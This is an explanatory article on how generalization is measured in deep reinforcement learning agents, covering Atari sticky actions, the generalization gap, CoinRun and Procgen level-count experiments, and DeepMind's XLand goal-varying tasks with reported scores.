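# Generalization in deep reinforcement learning agents trained on procedurally generated tasks, from CoinRun to XLand and Gato

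## How generalization is measured in a trained game-playing agent

In machine learning, generalization means good performance on cases that were absent from training. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to act in a game or simulated world, and it generalizes if, after mastering some levels or tasks, it can handle new ones. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere studied this ability using worlds generated by algorithms, which gave them a new level for every test. CoinRun (2018) was a platform game with randomly generated levels. XLand (2021) was a 3D world in which both the goals and the layouts varied, and Gato (2022) was a single network trained on Atari games, robot control and text. The results support different conclusions, partly because the experiments measured different things.

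### Agents, episodes and returns

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and picks an action, such as a joystick move. The game then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward, which may be zero for most of the game. The policy is the rule that picks the action. It is written π(a|o), the probability of action a given observation o, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. An episode is one play-through, from the start state to success, failure or time-out.

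The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of an episode's rewards with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a coin worth 10 points adds about 8.2 to the return if the agent reaches it after 20 steps and about 3.7 after 100. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to increase the average return over many episodes.

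Published scores are often the undiscounted sum of rewards. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observe that Atari agents generally do better on this measure when they train on the discounted sum. They also warn that a score is not always a sign of progress, since in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human player would see as the point of the game.

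### What an Atari score could not show

The Arcade Learning Environment, which lets learning programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games, became the field's usual test after 2013. Its best-known success was the Deep Q-Network (DQN) of 2015, which reached human-level scores on a large fraction of the games. Researchers usually trained an agent on one game and reported its score on that same game.

Atari scores are a weak measure of generalization because a program can score well by storing a good sequence of moves and replaying it without looking at the screen. This works because the Atari console had no source of random numbers, so a game always starts in the same state and the same joystick moves always lead to the same result. Some of the Atari research platform's designers built such a program, the Brute, which keeps a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried and follows the best one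 found so far. In an early comparison, it beat the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", where the game has a 25% chance at every step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148 and DQN's did not drop. Adoption was slow, and *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that many papers still relied on an older remedy, a random number of idle moves at the start, which leaves the rest of the game as predictable as before.

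Sticky actions can detect an agent that ignores the screen, but they are much less effective against one that has memorized how to respond to what it sees. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a maze game in which the agent had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. In the training mazes, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, with a probability of up to one half, and kept the result fixed for each maze. At one half, nothing learned in one maze could help in another, so a high training score could only come from memorization. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still scored close to the maximum. Neither sticky actions nor random starting positions reliably prevented or revealed this overfitting.

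Some Atari cartridges carry several modes of the same game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default mode and tested it on the others. It scored 259 in a Space Invaders mode where the shields slide from side to side, while an agent trained from scratch in that mode scored 754. In Freeway, a road-crossing game, the corresponding scores were 15.8 and 29.9 in a mode where the cars change speed.

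A harder mode might defeat a competent player as well, so these drops do not prove that the agent had learned the wrong thing. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making the games easier. For example, they stopped the cars in Freeway, and in Pong they froze the opponent's paddle while the ball moved towards the agent. About 130 people practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes, and their scores rose on 13 of the 15 modified games. The agents had trained with sticky actions for 200 million frames each. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, though its average across a wider set of variations stayed above the human reference. Agents do worse on the modified Pong because they learn to infer the ball's height from the opponent's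 paddle, which normally follows the ball, and scores on the unmodified game could not have revealed this.

### Generated levels and the generalization gap

Other branches of machine learning have long measured generalization by holding back part of the data for testing, but a game with only a few levels has little to hold back. Procedural generation removes this shortage by creating levels with an algorithm. The algorithm, or generator, starts from a number called a seed, which determines everything random about the level, such as where the walls and enemies go and perhaps what the background looks like. The same seed always produces the same level, so a researcher can use one list of seeds for training and another, with no overlap, for testing.

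Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes, then tested them on unseen mazes. The best agents reached the maximum reward on their training mazes in every case, so training scores alone could not distinguish them. Their scores on unseen mazes varied widely, rising with the number of training mazes and falling on harder types of maze. Agents trained on only 10 mazes did badly on every type.

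The usual mathematical description of such a setup is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) added a context, which selects one such process from a collection that shares the same states and actions. The paper's example was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device, none of which changes during a visit.

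At the start of each episode, the system draws a context c from a distribution p(c) and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. In games, the context is the seed or a list of settings, and it can determine the layout, physics and appearance of the game, and what earns reward. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a four-room maze where the context consists of the agent's starting square and direction, and the positions of the goal and doorways. The agent trains on 40 contexts and is tested on 40 others.

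Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put most of the field's experiments into this form. Write R(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c. The generalization gap is then

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathrm{train}}\,[R(\pi, c)] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathrm{test}}\,[R(\pi, c)]$$

or, in words, the average score on training levels minus the average score on unseen ones. A large gap is the mark of overfitting: the agent does well in training by exploiting what is peculiar to its training levels.

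Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a level of a game and nothing for failing. Agent A averages 9.5 on its training levels and 7.0 on unseen levels, a gap of 2.5. Agent B averages 6.5 and 6.0, a gap of 0.5. Agent C presses buttons at random and averages 0.5 on both, so its gap is zero. Ranking the agents by smallest gap would put C first and A last, even though A plays new levels best and C rarely finishes one. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents first by their score on the test levels, with the gap as a supplement. They still consider the gap useful, because someone who has to rely on an agent in a new setting might reasonably prefer B, whose training score better predicts how it will perform there.

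Seeds also have a drawback, according to the same survey, because each one determines everything about a level at once. A researcher who controls only the seed can choose only how many levels to train on. If the generator exposes its settings, researchers can run much more specific tests. They could train with up to five enemies and test with eight, or train on ice levels and night levels separately and test on ice at night. Such tests can be out of distribution, meaning that they use levels the training generator could never or almost never produce. A gap measured on fresh seeds from the same generator gives no information about how an agent would perform on those levels.

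### Zero-shot tests, few-shot adaptation and fine-tuning

Experiments that test an agent on "unseen" tasks differ a great deal in how much practice the agent gets before its score counts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that arrives in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the pots may be in any cupboard.

In a zero-shot test, an agent must complete a new task on its first attempt, with no practice on it and no further training. A robot cooking dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, may still open cupboards and remember what was in them, since a network with memory can adjust within a single episode. Kirk and colleagues explicitly allow this but exclude learning across several episodes.

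Few-shot adaptation tests an agent over several episodes of the same new task. The network's weights stay fixed, but its memory carries over between episodes, so the agent can explore in the first and perform better in the next. Beck and colleagues score such an agent by its returns over H episodes, leaving out the first K if the designers allow free practice. An agent becomes good at this by training on many tasks, with several episodes of each. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used between one and six tries per task in training and reset the memory only when the task changed. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes evaluation by the total return over the first k attempts at a new task, which is a zero-shot test when k = 1 and the agent has had no earlier practice.

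Fine-tuning changes the agent's weights by training it further on the new task, usually for far longer than a few episodes. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents OpenAI's Sonic benchmark, built from 58 human-made levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games. The benchmark kept 11 levels for testing and allowed a million steps of learning on each, roughly 18 hours of play. The score was the average over that whole period, so agents that learned quickly scored higher. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 1,489 when it started from scratch and 3,128 when it had first trained on the other levels. The difference is transfer, the effect that training on one task has on performance at another. Transfer can also be negative. Human players averaged 7,438 with an hour on each level.

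A fine-tuning score is very different from a zero-shot score, because an agent given a million steps on the test level can simply memorize it. In that comparison, a script that ignored the screen, tried button sequences and replayed the best of them averaged 1,904, more than PPO trained from scratch. Only a pretrained agent's advantage over one that starts untrained is evidence that it learned anything general.

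### More levels, more goals and rules, more domains

Researchers also use "diverse training" for at least three things.

An agent can train on more levels of one game, where the layout changes but the aim stays the same. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game of this kind. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced CoinRun's successor, Procgen, which contains 16 such games.

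Goals and rules can also vary within one simulated world. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) designed XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, because earlier agents had the same goal in testing as in training, even when they could handle new maps and opponents. Each XLand task consists of a layout, a goal for each player, and the other players, if there are any. The controls and basic physics are the same in every task.

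Breadth of domains is a separate measure. A domain is a family of tasks with its own observations, controls and dynamics, such as Atari games or stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato is the best-known attempt to cover many domains with one network. Most of the Atari results of the 2010s did not show this kind of breadth, because although the same learning algorithm was used for dozens of games, it trained a separate agent for each game.

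The three kinds are not equally common, partly because some take more work to build. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments suitable for testing generalization. The starting state varied in 42 of them and the appearance in 29, but the reward in only 20 and the dynamics in 19. Rearranging objects or recolouring them is easy to program. Varying the goal takes more design work, since the agent also needs a way to know what the goal is. So most of the evidence concerns levels, and an agent trained on many levels may still have had few different things to do.

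The evidence has five competing interpretations. The simplest is that agents generalize once they have trained on enough levels. A second is that varying the layouts is not enough, and that goals and rules have to vary too. A third is that generalization depends on the learner, meaning the network and the training algorithm, so a better learner would generalize better from the same levels. Work on curricula, the rules that decide which task an agent trains on next, suggests a fourth, that choosing tasks well matters more than adding more of them. The fifth, a sceptical one, is that agents learn to handle only what the generator varies, however many levels or tasks it produces.

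## The case for more levels: CoinRun and Procgen

On the simplest reading of the evidence, agents overfit because they see too few levels. An agent that trains on the same few dozen levels for millions of steps can reach a top score by memorizing them, so its training gives it no reason to learn a more general skill. With thousands of levels, memorizing each one becomes harder than learning to play the game, so the same algorithm should produce an agent that can handle new levels.

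This view came mainly from OpenAI. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues argued that agents need far more training levels to generalize well than earlier transfer research had used. They reported that with enough levels and training time, their algorithms learned a near-optimal policy for the whole game. The claim applies to new levels from the same generator, which all have the same goal.

### Sonic and the mazes

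OpenAI had already faced a shortage of levels with its Sonic benchmark, which drew them from three commercial games. Nichol and colleagues had only 47 training levels. They chose test levels whose objects and textures mostly also appeared in the training levels, but in different layouts. Reaching the end of a level was worth 9,000 points, with up to 1,000 more for speed.

The researchers trained one agent on all 47 levels with the PPO algorithm for hundreds of millions of steps. Its zero-shot score on the test levels hardly rose after the first few million steps. Its score after fine-tuning stopped improving at around 50 million steps, although the agent was still getting better at the training levels. The benefit of pretraining varied widely between levels. On one Green Hill Zone test level, the pretrained agent averaged 8,769 during its million steps of practice, against 2,478 for an agent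 that started from scratch and 8,166 for human players. On a Star Light Zone level, the pretrained agent did worse than the one that started from scratch, scoring 1,445 against 2,134.

OpenAI's public *Retro Contest* (2018) had a similar outcome. Of the programs submitted by 229 teams, the organizers tested the ten best on 11 new Sonic levels built by skilled designers. The winner scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, not far above the 4,070 of OpenAI's own pretrained PPO agent. The runner-up, with 4,446, had skipped the training levels and learned each test level from scratch, because joint training had lowered its scores. OpenAI's researchers later wrote in *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) that agents in this contest kept failing to generalize from the limited training data. But the contest could not show that having too few levels caused the failure, since nobody could produce several thousand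 more Sonic levels and see whether the scores improved.

Zhang and colleagues measured how agents' scores on unseen mazes changed with the number of training mazes. In the easiest version, the agent moves around an empty room of 9 by 9 squares. Two objects add 1 point each, two others subtract 1 point each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode, so a perfect score is 2.1. The agent loses a point if it runs out of time after 200 steps. On unseen mazes, agents with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

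The same study's experiments with randomly flipped rewards give some evidence about why more levels help. The flips affected only the training mazes. At a flip probability of 20%, an agent trained on 100 mazes scored 2.1 on them and 0.9 on unseen ones, so it had memorized the flipped rewards. Agents trained on 10,000 mazes scored 1.6 on them and 1.5 on unseen ones. The network apparently couldn't store that many exceptions and relied instead on the rule that held for most objects, which also worked in the unseen mazes.

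Zhang and colleagues also examined individual agents to find out why sticky actions and random starting positions so often failed to prevent or reveal memorization. An agent trained on 10 mazes behaved as if it had stored a rough table of what to do at each point in each maze. Sticky actions only push an agent a square or so off its route, where the table still gives a sensible move. In an unseen maze, the agent wandered around one corner until time ran out. Starting it far from its usual position could expose this weakness, but random starts missed a different kind of memorization in agents trained on many mazes with random rewards. These agents could find their way from anywhere and had memorized only which objects to collect. The researchers therefore recommended separate training and test levels even for highly random games.

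*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar pattern in simulated control tasks with continuous movements. Agents generalized better when trained on more seeds, though they overfitted more when their observations came from natural images.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game with an unlimited supply of levels. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right, past enemies, saws and chasms. Touching an obstacle or reaching the 1,000-step limit ends the episode, and the coin is the only source of reward. To make each level, the generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. Cobbe and colleagues made the game much simpler than Sonic so that existing algorithms could master it if they had enough levels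 to train on.

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, so the only difference was the variety of levels. Eight agents had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode. An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, and the researchers estimated that the ninth agent saw roughly 2 million levels, once each. By the same estimate, an agent with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times. The researchers ran the whole experiment five times with new training sets and measured each final score over 10,000 episodes without fine-tuning.

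The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with the larger of the two networks tested. The network's design comes from the IMPALA algorithm, but the agents were trained with PPO.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
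| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Training scores in the table stay within two points of each other, while the score on unseen levels rises by more than 30 points from the first row to the last. In the later Procgen version of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that an agent trained without seeing the screen still collected about half the available reward. Compared with that, the 66.6 in the first row shows that an agent trained on 100 levels had learned some general skill, but not much.

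In the last row, the agent never plays the same level twice, so it cannot overfit to particular levels. But more levels could not fully make up for the smaller network's limitations, and it reached only 90.0 on unseen levels even with the unlimited supply.

### How many levels are enough?

With 4,000 levels, the larger network came within 3 points of the score it reached with an unlimited supply, while the smaller one needed 16,000 to come that close to its own. Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games and found that the number of levels needed also depends heavily on the game.

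RandomMazes looks much plainer than CoinRun. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and the agent has 500 steps to find the goal, seeing only the 9 by 9 cells around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92.1% of those mazes and 68.1% of unseen ones. Each doubling of the training set added about 4 to 6 percentage points on unseen mazes, bringing the score to 93.1% with 32,000 mazes and 97.7% with 64,000. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of mazes scored 99.4%. Coming within 3 points of that took 64,000 mazes, 16 times as many levels as the larger network needed in CoinRun.

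Part of this difference may come from the learner. A maze agent sees so little at once that it has to remember where it has been, so the researchers added an LSTM, a memory component, to the network. They noted that it was unclear how well LSTMs suited such tasks. Still, the result suggests that how complicated a game looks is an unreliable guide to how many levels it requires.

CoinRun-Platforms, the other new game, scatters several coins across a larger level. The agent has to explore, sometimes retracing its steps, and dodge moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, with a bonus of 9 for collecting them all. The game is much harder than CoinRun, so the researchers trained each agent for 2 billion steps. With 100 training levels, agents averaged 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. With 6,400, the scores were 11.7 and 11.4, and with 25,600 they were 12.2 on both. Adding more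 levels still raised the score on unseen levels, to 13.8 with 102,400 levels, 15.2 with 409,600 and 15.9 with an unlimited supply.

CoinRun-Platforms uses a different scale, so the next table uses percentages to compare the games. It gives the smallest training set tested that met each of two standards: a gap under 5% of the training score, and a score on unseen levels at least 95% as high as that of agents trained on unlimited levels.

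| Game | Levels needed for a gap under 5% | Levels needed for 95% of the unlimited-supply score |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, larger network | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| CoinRun, smaller network | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| RandomMazes | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 6,400 | 409,600 |

The two standards agree for CoinRun and RandomMazes, but for CoinRun-Platforms they differ by a factor of 64. A researcher who looked only at the gap would have stopped adding levels at 6,400, where agents scored less than three quarters of what they could have reached with more levels and the same training time.

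These thresholds are approximate. The researchers tested only certain set sizes, each four times the previous one in CoinRun-Platforms, and the score with 409,600 levels was less than a tenth of a point above the 95% mark. Training in that game was also unfinished at 2 billion steps, since agents with unlimited levels took about 6 billion to level off, at a score of around 20. Some of the benefit of extra levels at 2 billion steps may therefore come from faster learning, and the experiment doesn't show whether agents with 25,600 levels would eventually have caught up.

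### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In CoinRun-Platforms, the score on the training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The fall matches experience elsewhere in machine learning, where a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the surprising rise to what they called an implicit curriculum.

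A reinforcement learning agent has to reach a reward by chance before it can learn from it. In a hard level, an untrained agent may never reach one, however many times it tries. If the training set also includes easy levels, the agent finds its first rewards there and learns skills that make rewards in harder levels easier to reach. This works only if the skills carry over from one training level to another. With a small set, the agent tends to memorize each level separately, so success in one does little for the rest. With a large set, general skills help the agent during training as well as in the test.

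An experiment with Procgen supports the first part of this explanation. For each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level and trained an agent on that level alone. After 200 million steps, the average score was zero in all eight games. The same algorithm makes progress in these games when it trains on many levels, so some of the difficulty came from the lack of variety. However, the researchers chose the levels for their difficulty, and neither the CoinRun paper nor the Procgen paper reports the more direct test of removing the easy levels from a large training set.

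More varied levels may also affect what the network represents. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a CoinRun agent's network, proposed a "diversity hypothesis" that networks should become easier to interpret as their training environments become more diverse. The evidence was a relationship between how interpretable the networks were and how well they generalized.

### Sixteen games

CoinRun and its two companions gave only narrow support for a general claim, so OpenAI built Procgen to broaden the evidence. Its 16 games borrow from arcade classics. In Leaper, the agent crosses busy roads and hops between logs on a river. In Heist, it collects coloured keys to reach a gem behind locked doors. In FruitBot, it steers through gaps in walls, picking up fruit and avoiding everything else. The generators vary the layouts, the backgrounds and images, and where and when objects appear. Researchers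 normally train a separate agent for each game, so the results still concern generalization across levels of a single game.

For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms. According to OpenAI, agents in all 16 games needed at least 500 to 1,000 training levels to generalize to new levels at all. Partly for that reason, the standard Procgen test of generalization uses 500 training levels. In a few games the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agents also played the training levels badly.

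Games with less variation seem to need fewer levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Andres, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) compared two Procgen games, Ninja and Climber, with four tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. About 1,000 levels were enough to close the generalization gap in MiniGrid, while the Procgen games needed more than 10,000. The comparison is loose because the MiniGrid agents used a different training method, which included imitating their own best episodes, and the Procgen curves came from OpenAI's original experiment.

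Andres and colleagues also saw the effect of too few levels in agents trained to copy recorded play. In one MiniGrid task, an agent trained on recordings from about 250 levels averaged a return of around 0.4 across the full range of levels, where the best possible is about 0.92. Further reinforcement learning on 10,000 levels brought agents to an optimal policy. The recordings held only 10,000 moves, so agents trained on them alone were short of data as well as levels.

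### A fixed sequence of levels

Cobbe and colleagues also used Procgen to directly test the way researchers had long trained agents on Atari, where a game presents the same challenges in the same order every time. They had agents play a fixed sequence of Procgen levels at the easier of two difficulty settings. Each episode began on the first level, moved to the next level whenever the agent completed one, and ended at any failure. The sequence was endless in principle, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game.

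During training, agents in most games became competent at the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like progress. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, scores collapsed, which led them to conclude that the agents had "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". This result is expected given the level-count experiments, since an agent that rarely passes level 20 has trained on far fewer than the 500 levels it would need. Adding more levels to the end of the sequence would not have helped, because the agent would never have reached them.

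### The 2020 competition

In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues describe the 2020 Procgen contest, which attracted 545 participants and measured how the supply of training levels affected many different programs. The organizers added four games that entrants never saw, then used each finalist's program to train a new agent for each of the 20 games. Each agent could train for 8 million steps, a twenty-fifth of the usual Procgen allowance, and for at most two hours on one graphics processor. One track limited training to 200 levels per game, while the other set no limit. Both tested the agents on 1,000 randomly chosen levels.

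To average over games with different scoring systems, the organizers used a normalized score:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here R is the agent's average score in a game, R_min is roughly what an agent can earn without seeing the screen, and R_max is roughly the best achievable score. In CoinRun, where R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, an agent that averages 8 gets a normalized score of 0.6.

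The organizers' PPO baseline averaged 0.200 with 200 levels and 0.370 with unlimited levels. All ten finalists did better without the limit, by 0.14 to 0.32, although teams could enter a different program in each track. More levels therefore helped a wide range of algorithms, even when training was short. The same team won both tracks, scoring 0.608 with 200 levels and 0.768 with unlimited levels. Its agents did much better with 200 levels than the baseline did with unlimited levels, so within this training budget the choice of learner mattered more than the number of levels.

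## The case for more kinds of task: XLand and the Adaptive Agent

An agent trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels can finish nearly any new one, but its goal is the same in every level. It has never had to fetch an object, hide from an opponent or work with a partner, and more CoinRun levels would not teach it to. The argument for more kinds of task is that an agent will acquire general skill only if its goals and rules vary as well as its levels.

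DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) attributed the narrowness of earlier agents to a lack of training data, with each different task counting as one data point. Even AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had to train separately on each game. Stooke and colleagues designed XLand to vary the goals as well as the layouts, and warned that even agents that competed with top professional players could fail completely if the goal changed.

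### Worlds, objects and goals

Each player sees XLand's 3D environment in first person. A task's layout, or world, is a walled rectangle of tiles at different heights, joined by ramps, and contains objects and up to three players. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow, and players can carry them. Each player also has a gadget, which either freezes an object in place for five seconds or removes an object or another player from the game for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position.

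An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. At each step, the agent receives an image, information about any object it is holding, and a coded description of its own goal. It does not receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

A goal is a logical formula made of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". Predicates use four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their negations. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. Let φ_ij(s) be 1 if predicate j of option i is true in state s, and 0 if it is false. The reward for goal g is then

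$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. The agent therefore earns 1 point for each step in which its goal is met.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent must either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. The table shows the reward in three successive situations.

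| Situation | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stands empty-handed by the yellow sphere and sees the opponent, who is also empty-handed | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 | 1 |
| The opponent picks up the yellow sphere and stays close | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| The agent picks up a purple sphere without moving away | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 1 |

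If the agent reaches the first situation after 200 steps and nothing changes until the end, its undiscounted return is 700.

This notation can express familiar games very briefly. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". What an agent has to do to meet a goal also depends on the world. If the goal is to be near a purple sphere, the agent can stand still if it starts next to one, but it has to search if the sphere is out of sight, or intercept the sphere if it is rolling down a slope.

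Stooke and colleagues calculated that XLand allows more than 10^18 goals and 10^37 two-player games, using about 200 predicates and goals with three options of three predicates each. A world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10^16 possible layouts. These figures greatly overstate the number of different skills, because replacing a yellow sphere with a purple one creates a new goal. The researchers assumed that such a change barely affects a goal's difficulty.

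### Scoring by percentiles

An average score would be misleading in XLand. An agent might earn nearly 900 points on a task that it can complete by standing still, and far fewer on one where it has to outwit an opponent, so the easy tasks would dominate. Stooke and colleagues instead compared each agent with the best play they knew of:

$$\text{normalized score}(\pi, g) = \frac{\mathrm{perf}(\pi, g)}{\max_{\pi'} \mathrm{perf}(\pi', g)}$$

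Here perf(π, g) is the average return of policy π on goal g over many worlds, when it plays with the mixture of co-players that leaves it with the least reward. The maximum is the best result that any available trained agent or mixture of these agents can guarantee.

The researchers then sorted an agent's normalized scores from lowest to highest and recorded every percentile from 0 to 50. A score of 80% at the 10th percentile means the agent reaches at least 80% of the best known result on nine tenths of the games. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more.

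This rule favours breadth. A specialist that scores 100% on four games out of ten and zero on the rest has a higher average than a generalist that scores 30% on all ten (40% against 30%). But the generalist ranks higher, because the specialist's score is zero at every percentile up to the 50th. Stooke and colleagues also reported participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward.

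Their test set paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. The training tasks came from a similar generator that excluded the test games and worlds, so most of the test consisted of new combinations of familiar predicates. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. The training generator would produce many of these very rarely or never.

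### Five generations

Learning from scratch was difficult in such a varied space, so the researchers trained five generations of agents. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also became one of its co-players. An automatic filter kept each agent's training tasks from being too easy or too hard.

For the first two generations, the researchers just wanted agents to do something, so they rewarded an agent for meeting its goal, then undoing it, then meeting it again, which encouraged it to move objects around. The best agent after two generations earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its normalized score was only 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward. By DeepMind's count, each agent in the fifth generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks,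 drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

The final agent earned reward on 95% of the test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that people could not have solved the rest either. Most of those required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the target out of reach. Earning reward is a weak standard, though, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough.

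The percentile scores are stronger evidence. The final agent reached 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median, so it played most games about as well as the best agents in the comparison, and often better. Scores can exceed 100% because nobody knew the best achievable score, so the standard came from other trained agents. On the hand-written tasks, the agent's average return was 585. No agent can score more than 900, so this was at least 65% of the best possible result.

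### Games the agent had never played

Hide and seek and capture the flag are the best-known of the hand-written tasks. In capture the flag, cubes serve as flags, and a player earns reward while both its own cube and its opponent's are touching the floor of its base. The best fourth-generation agent could reach the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way back to its base, while the fifth-generation agent usually found its way. In hide and seek, the fifth-generation agent moved away from the seeker when hiding and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform. When seeking, it followed its opponent closely, whereas the fourth-generation agent tended to stand still once the hider was in view.

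Stooke and colleagues also saved 13 versions of the final agent at different points in training and had every pair play hide and seek in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better in both roles, although none had trained on the game or against the others, so skills learned in other games must have carried over. Some of those games were similar to hide and seek, however, in that the agent had to see another player who was pursuing a different goal.

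The agent sometimes succeeded in worlds unlike any in training. Training worlds always had a route to the upper floors, but one test world had no ramp to the target's floor. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another test, it had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It rearranged the cubes for about 50 seconds until they formed a line that met the goal, then stopped. Since the agent could not see its reward, it must have had some way of recognizing success, and the researchers could detect from its network's activity whether the goal was currently met.

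A more modest interpretation of these cases is that throwing things around may be a habit that often works when the agent has no better option. DeepMind acknowledged that many of the behaviours looked accidental, even though they occurred consistently. An experiment with 500 simple tasks gives stronger evidence that the agent used its goal description. The researchers changed the goal a third of the way through an extended episode, which had never happened in training. The agent then did almost exactly as well as when it started fresh with the new goal.

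### Fine-tuning on new tasks

Stooke and colleagues next trained the final agent for a further 100 million steps on each of several hand-written tasks. This took about 30 minutes of computing and roughly 110,000 episodes per task. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch for the same number of steps.

| Agent | Average score, as a share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
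| Final agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final agent, fine-tuned | 77% |

These percentages understate the share of the best possible score, because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects and would score less than 900. Agents trained from scratch earned nothing on most of the tasks. Fine-tuning also taught the general agent to lure another player onto a particular floor, which it could not do zero-shot.

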